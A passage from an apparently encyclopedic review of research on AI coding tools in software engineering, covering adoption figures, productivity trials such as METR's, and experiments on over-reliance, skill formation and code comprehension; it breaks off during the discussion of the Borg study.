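# Language models in routine engineering and coding work: effects on how engineers write and review code

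## How code is written and reviewed, and what AI tools now do

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, checking and maintaining computer programs. Since 2022 engineers have handed a growing part of this work to large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text and code and produce more on request. At some companies the models now write most of the code, and engineers spend more of their time describing what they want and checking the results. Most of the research covers people who write software, so it offers little evidence about civil or mechanical engineers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields, because software is by far the most advanced application of generative AI.

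### From a task to a release

Suppose a customer complains that the export button in a web application has stopped working. Someone on the team writes this up as an issue, which is an entry in a shared list of tasks where colleagues can discuss the work. An engineer takes it on and opens a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't disturb anyone else's. The engineer then finds the fault and edits one or more files. The next step is the tests, small programs that run a piece of the software and compare the result with the expected one. A careful engineer adds a test that triggers the export and checks the resulting file, so that the same fault cannot return unnoticed.

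The engineer saves the work as a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description, which the team can later undo as a unit. The engineer then submits one or more commits for review as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the shared code (Meta calls this a "diff"). In code review, someone other than the author reads the pull request, comments on particular lines, and either approves it or asks for changes. The author revises, and the exchange continues until the team accepts the change or drops it. Accepting the pull request into the shared code is called merging. The fix for the broken button reaches customers only with a release, when the team packages the code under a new version number with a list of what has changed. If the fix breaks something else, the team can revert it by making a further change that undoes it.

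Finding defects is the best-known reason for review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists several others: improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership. A tool that caught every bug would still leave many of these purposes unmet. A reviewer of the export fix might notice a defect, such as a failure on an empty table, or point out that the author has rewritten a function the team already had. The reviewer may also learn how exports work, and a newly hired author may pick up the team's habits from the comments. Afterwards two people know the change and share responsibility for it, which matters if exports fail again while one of them is on holiday.

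Review also takes a good deal of time, even though it developed as a lighter substitute for code inspection, an older practice with formal meetings and assigned roles. When Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, the median developer reported spending six to ten hours a week on review.

### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete came first. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software development, launched its Copilot assistant in June 2022. Copilot suggested the next lines of code as the engineer typed, and the engineer accepted or ignored each suggestion. In the export example, the engineer would still have had to find the fault, choose which files to change, assemble the commit and answer the reviewer. After ChatGPT launched that November, engineers also began asking chatbots for snippets and explanations, at first by copying text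 between two windows.

Early in 2025 several of these products became coding agents, language models that plan, edit files and run commands to complete a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its agent Claude Code as a research preview that February. An engineer types a description of the broken button, and the agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The engineer watches, corrects the agent where necessary, approves the changes and remains responsible for fitting them into the shared code. Demirer and colleagues call these tools synchronous agents because the engineer supervises them in real time.

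Agents that work alone followed within months. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that engineers can assign issues to, as they would to a colleague. It starts a machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request for the engineer to merge, send back or discard. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can also work this way. The same product can serve in both modes, so in practice the modes differ in the size of the task and how closely the engineer supervises the work.

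Longer assignments became practical because the models improved quickly. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* traces this improvement with a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a person would need. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that.

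For work that an agent produces and a person checks, Demirer and colleagues use a simple formula. Let *a* be the amount of work the agent turns out, *h* the time a person spends reviewing it, and φ the amount that a person can review in a unit of time. The useful output is then

min(*a*, φ*h*),

the smaller of the two quantities. If an agent opens ten pull requests in a day and the engineer has time to review four properly, the team gains four. The formula builds in the assumption that unreviewed work is worth nothing, which a team that merges without reading would dispute. It does make plain why a faster agent need not mean more finished software, and Anthropic, for one, reports that human review has become a bottleneck. In the same model, autocomplete helps only with lines of code, while an agent working alone can carry a change as far as the pull request. Deciding on projects and making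 releases remain with people in all three generations.

### Routine and creative work

Routine work is well specified and repetitive, and its results are easy to check. It includes writing boilerplate (the standard code that almost every program of a given type needs), writing simple tests, and updating dependencies (the outside packages a program relies on). Creative work needs judgement about what to build and how. It includes design, architecture (how a large program is divided into parts), and any problem the team has not met before.

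Anthropic describes a similar progression in its engineers' careers. Junior engineers get tasks such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it." More experienced engineers get a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

A single task can contain both kinds. The export button may need a one-line repair, or it may have failed because customers' tables have grown too large to export while they wait. In the second case, someone has to choose between splitting the file, emailing a link later and capping the size. An agent can propose these options and write the code and tests for any of them, but Demirer and colleagues assume in their model that choosing among them still requires human judgement.

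The line between routine and creative work also doesn't match the line between what agents can and can't do. Anthropic describes an incident in which an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of model-training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the systems with very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. That work would normally take two or three days. Nobody had specified the problem, but the result was easy to check by seeing whether the crash recurred.

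### How much engineers use the tools

Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) puts the share of developers using AI tools at 44% in 2023 and 62% a year later. DORA, a long-running Google Cloud research programme on software teams, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report. Salva's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 90% of them used AI, a "14% increase" on the previous year. Google meant percentage points, since TechTarget reported the 2024 figure as 76%. The Stack Overflow and DORA surveys reached different people, so their figures can't be combined into a single trend.

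Adoption in this sense includes people who ask a chatbot one question a week, so daily use is a more telling measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure for 2026 of over 70% of developers reporting that they use AI daily. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users averaged 20 hours a week with it.

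Anthropic is an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August its interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the amended filing that the company made on 2 November as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to that filing, Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024. The 90% figure is the best known. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) appeared on 27 October, the day after Anthropic submitted its original *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to US regulators.

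### Why the share of code is a poor measure

The share of code that a model writes does not measure the time it saves or the value it adds. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand. If a model now writes 90 of those lines, its share is 90%, but the engineer could save most of the day or lose time, depending on how long it takes to instruct the model and to check and repair its code. If the engineer still writes 100 lines by hand and has a model generate another 900 for charts that nobody opens, the share is again 90%, but the model adds almost no value.

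The percentage also depends on what the company counts. In October 2025, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had said that models were writing 90% of the code there, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged lines at roughly 50%, and closer to 90% only if single-use scripts were included. Anthropic later drew the same distinction. Its May 2026 figure of over 80% covers lines merged into production that it could attribute to Claude, while its leaders' estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. Other programs automatically generated some of the remaining code, so people did not write all of it by hand.

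Volume has its own problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all share these assumptions, tried to work out what the eightfold rise could mean for a researcher's whole output. In the simplest version,

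*U* = *M*^β,

where *M* is the growth in code, β the share of working time that went on coding before AI, and *U* the growth in total output if nothing else speeds up. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. The answer hardly changes if extra code can partly replace the other work, or is useful only alongside it. It drops if the new code is wordier. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, and at the middle of that range the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4. Some of the rest may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks. Kwa's central guess was a gain of about 2.5 times. That is well short of both the eightfold rise in code and the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's own research staff estimated, at the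 median, in a March poll.

Developers can report smaller time savings from AI even when its use is widespread. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year.

### What each kind of study can show

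A randomised trial assigns people or tasks by chance to a group with AI or a group without it. Other differences between the groups tend to cancel out, so researchers can attribute any remaining gap in results to the tool. Trials are usually small and short, and by 2026 they had become hard to run. Kwa reports that METR could not conduct one because developers preferred to use AI.

A difference-in-differences study compares the change among people who adopted a tool with the change among those who didn't over the same period. If adopters go from 10 pull requests a month to 14 while the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is two pull requests a month. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but people choose when to adopt, so the groups may differ in other ways. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already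 far more prolific than their coworkers. Demirer and colleagues use a related method that matches each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

Surveys and interviews show what engineers notice, prefer and worry about, much of which company records don't capture, but they are weak evidence about speed. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. People who respond may also differ from those who don't. Newman and colleagues drew on 2,590 responses, but their response rate was 9%.

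A case report describes what happened in one company or project. It can show that something is possible and suggest how it happened, but it can't show how often it happens elsewhere. For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it, but that engineer works for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

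## Randomised trials of how much faster engineers work

### The autocomplete trials

The most repeated figure on AI and coding speed comes from a single two-hour exercise. In the spring of 2022, a team from Microsoft, GitHub and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 95 programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that programmers with Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it, meaning they took 55.8% less time. According to a review of research on AI-assisted programming, *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later attempt to extend the result to a broader population produced a smaller figure.

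Google ran one of those attempts. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Peng's team had found its programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and that about half earned less than $10,000 a year. The Google team recruited 96 of the company's own engineers in the summer of 2024 and gave them a task closer to their normal work. Each engineer started from ten files containing 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logged messages from a made-up product. The task ended when all the tests passed. Much of the difficulty was in navigating unfamiliar code and Google's internal systems.

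Paradis and colleagues tested Google's internal AI tools in a randomised trial in mid-2024. Engineers in the AI group had autocomplete, a feature that adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting edits in plain English. After the researchers adjusted for experience and other differences, the AI group took about 21% less time than the control group, but the margin of error was large. Engineers who normally spent more of the day coding seemed to gain more from AI, though that difference could have been chance. The researchers warned that the result might not hold for other tools or later years.

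*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers months of ordinary work, which neither of the trials above does. It pools three experiments that companies ran while deciding whether to adopt Copilot. Microsoft began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers. Accenture followed in July 2023 with 320, and that autumn an unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers, in random order, to use Copilot. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

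Sparse output data and low uptake complicated the experiments. Before the trial, the average Microsoft developer completed fewer than one pull request a week, and in most weeks the count was zero. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but soon afterwards the control group got access too. Comparing everyone offered the tool with everyone else would therefore have understated the effect of using it. Cui and colleagues used the random offer as an instrument, scaling up the difference in output according to how much the offer changed actual use. If an offer persuades half of a group to use a tool and the whole group's output rises by 5%, the implied gain among those it persuaded is 10%.

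Cui and colleagues estimated that developers who used an AI coding assistant completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 6% to about 46%. If working hours and the size of pull requests stayed the same, 26% more tasks would mean about 21% less time on each. Pull requests may have become smaller, since an engineer can split one change into two, but Cui and colleagues argue that a company's own conventions keep their scope fairly stable. At Microsoft, the only company where they could check, recent hires and developers in junior posts completed more tasks, while those with longer tenure or more senior titles showed no significant increase.

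A smaller trial, *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), studied how regular use changes engineers' opinions of AI coding tools. It followed engineers at a large software company for three weeks, some newly given Copilot and others asked to avoid it. On a five-point scale, the new users' agreement that they liked AI coding tools rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and their agreement that the tools were useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly. Some said they enjoyed even the wrong suggestions, because these got them thinking about a problem differently.

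The company's activity records showed no significant change in code written, pull requests or time spent coding. This is weak evidence that the tool had no effect. Only 106 people remained in the final sample, including 42 who had used Copilot before the study. About a quarter of the control group said they had tried AI tools anyway, a quarter of the new users never opened their tool, and many diaries described days of meetings with no coding. Still, engineers became much fonder of the tool over the three weeks.

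### METR's trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure time spent on real work. They thought Peng's HTTP server task was a poor guide because it probably resembled much of the models' training data and the programmers could see the tests. They also distrusted counts of pull requests and lines of code, which can rise without more work getting done.

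METR recruited 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

Each developer listed real issues, splitting any that would take longer than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each issue, so the decision could not influence which tasks were listed. The developers recorded their screens, submitted their pull requests for normal review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the total time. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7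 Sonnet.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To compare the two groups, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. The forecast is there because some tasks are simply bigger than others. By chance, the AI group had drawn slightly harder ones, and a plain comparison of averages would have given 34% more time with AI. After the correction the figure was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

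The developers and outside experts had generally predicted the opposite. The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists surveyed by METR predicted a cut of 39% on average, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers' forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, and on the tasks where they expected AI to help most, it did not slow them down. But they misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down overall. An engineer does a given task only once, by one method, so has no other time to compare it with. Becker and colleagues also considered whether AI made the work easier rather than quicker. Some developers said the work took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, but others noticed no difference in effort.

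### Why they were slower

The METR team tested 20 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on nine. The trial was too small to settle any one of them, and the team calls this part of the work speculative.

The five likely causes of the slowdown are related. The developers knew their code extremely well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in. The projects were big and old, and developers complained that the model made strange edits in distant parts of the code. Much of what they knew had never been written down, such as which odd-looking lines had to stay to support older data. As a result, the model often failed. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes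 to its code. They spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. The fifth cause was the developers' optimism about AI. Using it was optional, so they could have stopped if they had noticed they were losing time.

The evidence counts against most explanations that attribute the slowdown to flaws in the study. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so a couple of outliers did not produce the result. The slowdown remained when the researchers looked only at developers who used similar editors whether or not AI was allowed, and when they measured time from the recordings instead of the developers' own reports. They found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Most developers used the best models then available, so outdated models don't explain the result either.

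Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed about as much as the rest, and nobody improved noticeably over the first 50 hours. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, which could mean the tool takes a long time to master or could reflect something particular to that developer. It is also unclear whether AI led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Waiting for the model took up about 4% of their time, too little to explain much of the slowdown on its own.

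Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows most programmers down. Their explanations suggest that AI would speed up a newcomer to a small, new project, who has less of an advantage over the model in knowing the code. They also expected more reliable models to speed up even the developers in the study, and by the summer there were signs of that. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant could accept having been slower with AI in February but found it much harder to believe that models released since then would have the same effect.

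### METR's trial of late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they did not trust its results. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and younger projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks, which were again randomised individually. By then, many of the developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

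For the returning developers, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. The first trial estimated a 19% increase, but the difference between that and the returning group's result may not reflect a change in AI's effect. The returning group included only ten of the original 16 people, who did different tasks for lower pay, and the intervals for the two estimates overlap.

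METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely not to take part. The drop in pay from $150 an hour probably made this worse.

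Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts five of them to 90 minutes and the other five to 40, saving 35% overall. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI cuts to 40 minutes, the saving on the remaining seven is only 24%. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because it covers only the tasks on the list.

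This had already begun in the first trial, where the participant quoted above held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. Becker and colleagues checked whether developers abandoned tasks after random assignment and found that this did not explain the slowdown, but the check could not detect tasks that developers never submitted. Some of the original 19% slowdown may therefore reflect the same bias, though fewer developers were so attached to their AI tools then.

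Agents caused a different problem with measuring time, because developers do other things while an agent runs. Suppose an agent runs for 50 minutes on a task and the developer spends another ten instructing it and checking the result. If the developer reports an hour, the task looks no quicker than an hour's work by hand, even though they had 50 minutes free for other work. Reporting only the ten minutes requires them to remember how they divided an afternoon between several jobs. Participants told METR they found these times hard to report.

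Some developers also failed to finish tasks once they learned that AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

These biases mostly hide gains from AI. The effect of two of METR's other concerns is less clear. Developers said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted, so a large time saving might be on work that was not worth much. They also said that the quality of the finished code sometimes differed between the two conditions. METR notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits how far off the estimates can be. It concludes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial provides only very weak evidence of how much.

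### Substitutes and later trials

When the trial ran into problems, METR tried cheaper methods. In one exercise, a METR researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff had run in January (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher divided this by the time the person had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times. The researcher treats these as a loose upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity was much smaller. The transcripts cover only work for which staff had chosen to use Claude Code, and staff had plenty of other work each week.

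Questionnaires are even cheaper to run, but they rely on people's own sense of how much AI helps them, which can be wrong. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Their answers came to 1.3 times the value without AI for March 2025, estimated in retrospect, and 2 times for March 2026. The survey covered value rather than speed, and its respondents were not the developers from METR's trial, but March 2025 fell within the period when that trial measured a slowdown. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR suspects is because they had its earlier findings in mind.

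The field lacks a good trial of today's agents among working engineers. The productivity studies reviewed in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) all concerned autocomplete or chat. METR's trials included agents, and in early 2025 developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, but the later trial had all the problems described above. Demirer and colleagues found larger increases in coding activity with each generation of tool, though their data came from records of ordinary work, without random assignment.

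To get around the refusals, a Stanford team registered a one-day experiment at a large IT services company in India (Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*). The team randomly assigned 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to turn up. The company switched off everyone's existing AI tools without warning. Participants learned only when they logged in whether they had no AI, Copilot with Anthropic's small Haiku model, or Copilot with its stronger models as well, so they could not stay away because they disliked their assignment. They also could not choose the tasks on the list.

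The engineers worked on 14 programming tasks in an application whose code had never been online, and hidden tests determined their scores. For half the day they received precise specifications, and for the other half they had to extract the same requirements from the transcript of a conversation with a colleague who didn't program. Bennett and colleagues predict that AI will help less when engineers work from the transcript. The result would be useful evidence on whether AI's advantage depends on someone having already specified the work.

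The experiment took place on 7 and 8 August, and the registry entry contains no results. Any results will also have limits, because a day is short and the researchers removed any task that the strongest model could solve from the written specification at the first attempt. This excludes some of the routine work on which an engineer can save the most time. Employees without coding skills always had AI because the team thought it unfair to make them program without it. The researchers therefore set these employees' score without AI to zero instead of measuring it.

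Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Claude Code outside engineering. Researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, access to the tool. Recruiting people who don't yet depend on a tool is a sensible way to avoid METR's problem, but the results apply to late adopters, not enthusiasts. After six months, the 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group and were more likely to use AI for cleaning and analysing data, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, and engineers finish most of their work far sooner, so the lack of extra papers is weak evidence about software work.

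### Different measures of productivity

Trials on the same subject often measure different things. Peng's team timed an exercise, Cui's team counted pull requests, and METR timed tasks that the developers had chosen. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, with each study typically using five.

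Studies can also use the same name for different measurements. Researchers have recorded the time to complete a task in minutes, as a percentage, as a questionnaire score and as a theme in interviews. Wittig and colleagues judged that they could not sensibly average the effect sizes, so they counted how many results were positive, negative or neutral. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those from objective measures. Negative and neutral results were both more common among the objective measures. Wittig and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because several results often came from the same paper.

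Some of the difference comes from how researchers word their questions. An engineer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it slowed them down. A researcher who counts that answer as neutral cannot record a slowdown.

In the 27 papers that set out to study productivity directly, Wittig and colleagues found 44 contextual factors that the researchers thought might have influenced their results, such as experience with the tool or the difficulty of the task. The typical paper discussed one. The paper on METR's first trial discussed 21, partly because its result was surprising. Researchers who find the speedup they expected have less reason to look for other explanations. Developer experience came up most often. Juniors generally gained more from AI, while the results for senior developers ranged from gains to losses.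 Borg and colleagues, who used realistic maintenance tasks, found no significant time saving in some phases of the work.

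## Experiments on skill, understanding and the code left to others

Most speed trials stop timing when the engineer hands in the code, so they don't measure the later problems caused by faults nobody noticed or by code its author can't explain. Researchers have since run experiments on these problems.

### How over-reliance arises

Over-reliance means accepting AI output with less checking than its error rate and the stakes call for. An engineer who runs a throwaway script without reading it may be making a sensible choice. One who does the same with the code that charges customers' cards probably isn't. Suppose the code contains a serious fault with probability *p*, a check taking *c* minutes would catch the fault with probability *d*, and leaving it in would cost *L* minutes of repairs. The check is worth doing when

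*pdL* > *c*.

If there is a 5% chance of a fault, a check catches half of all faults, and a repair takes ten hours, the engineer should be willing to spend up to 15 minutes checking.

Engineers can easily misjudge these quantities when a model writes the code. The code tends to look competent whether or not it is right, so engineers who judge it by appearance will set *p* too low. Checking it properly means understanding a solution they didn't devise, which can take longer than generating it did. Running tests is quicker, but a test covers only the cases its author thought of. For example, a login page can pass every test of whether customers can log in and still store their passwords unprotected.

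For *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) interviewed 33 people after a programming experiment. Ten admitted that they had checked the model's code only superficially. One described this as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self. The model saved participants about ten minutes a task, but screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking.

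Over-reliance on a language model can let a fault through, stop the engineer from learning, or leave code that the next person struggles to change. These harms can occur separately. For example, an engineer may learn nothing from a flawless program, or may understand a program well even though it has a security hole.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

The best-known experiment on learning comes from Anthropic's research programme. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several jobs at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio as fast as possible. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took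 a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a hundred trials. Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, and nobody in the AI group did.

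The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI, and fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think this practice with errors explains much of the difference. Their quiz tested the knowledge needed to supervise a model's work and left out questions about writing code, because an engineer can look up syntax or ask a model for it.

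They also watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the model write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
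| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Asked the model repeatedly to debug or check | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as the control group or better. Retyping the model's code by hand took longer than pasting it and didn't noticeably improve quiz scores. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable, so the table can't show that a delegator would have learned more by asking questions.

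Students show a similar pattern. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 students in which the AI group averaged 0.89 out of 1 on the programming task, against 0.69 for the group without AI. On a quiz about the content straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 0.41 against 0.53, and the gap was about the same 48 hours later. The AI group had therefore learned less in the session but did not forget faster. On one task the students without AI worked for nearly twice as long, so some of their advantage on the quiz may come from spending more time with the material. That explanation fits Shen and Tamkin's result less well, because their two groups took about equally long.

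Other researchers have found the opposite. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The same review covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which people who had used an assistant later performed worse without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

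These results may be less contradictory than they look. If people who ask for explanations gain and people who ask for answers lose, the average effect depends on how many of each a trial recruits. This explanation is plausible but not established, because none of the trials assigned participants to one style or the other.

### Understanding one's own code

An engineer may know the language and the library and still not understand a particular program that a model wrote. When a team makes changes that nobody has fully read or thought through, it loses its understanding of its own code. Researchers call this accumulated loss cognitive debt.

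Oertel and colleagues measured this in individuals. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java problems. Each participant solved one by hand and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted faults in both of the participant's solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third problem, and asked the participant, without prior warning, to find them.

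Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the model and 66.9% in code they had never seen. The search took about two minutes in their own code and half a minute longer in code produced with the model. The extra half minute is small compared with the ten minutes saved in writing the code. The missed faults are more serious, since in ordinary work they would have stayed in the program. Participants did worst when most of their final code came from the model and they had pasted the task description into it instead of writing their own request.

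Only about half of the participants noticed a difference in their understanding. When asked to rate it before the test, 18 of 33 gave both pieces of code the same score, 12 rated their own code higher and three rated the model's higher. The problems were small, and the researchers used Qwen3-32B, a model they could run on their own machines. A stronger model might leave engineers less to fix and so reduce their understanding, or it might write code closer to what they expected.

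In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had a coding agent that edited the files directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, and extended the game with only the limited chatbot to help.

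The agent's users built a more complete game in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions. Novices using the agent handed in games as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood their own games less well, so a teacher or manager could not have told the two groups apart from the result alone. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. Most students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

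The agent's users did slightly better at the extension task, apparently because they started from a more complete game. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot's users did better. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the randomly assigned groups, because the tool affected how good the first version was. The experiment had no group working entirely without AI.

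Two smaller trials that Oertel and colleagues review found less harm. In one, with 15 participants, Copilot improved performance on existing code but not understanding of it. In the other, with 21 participants, understanding was about the same with and without AI. Trials this small could easily miss a gap like the one Oertel and colleagues found.

### Code that someone else has to extend

Engineers spend much of their time changing code that other people wrote. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI-assisted code makes this harder. They recruited volunteers in late 2024, and 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, completed one of two tasks. The February 2026 version frames the result differently from earlier versions and separates what the researchers randomised from what they only observed.

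In the first phase, developers added a feature to a recipe-finding web application of about 2,500 lines of Java. They produced 37 solutions without AI assistants and 39 with them, most often Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. The median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, and the researchers estimated a speedup of 55.9% for habitual AI users. These figures are observational because the researchers assigned developers who already preferred working with AI to the AI group, to discourage the others from using it secretly. The two groups therefore differed from the start. For example, the AI group had more Java beginners.

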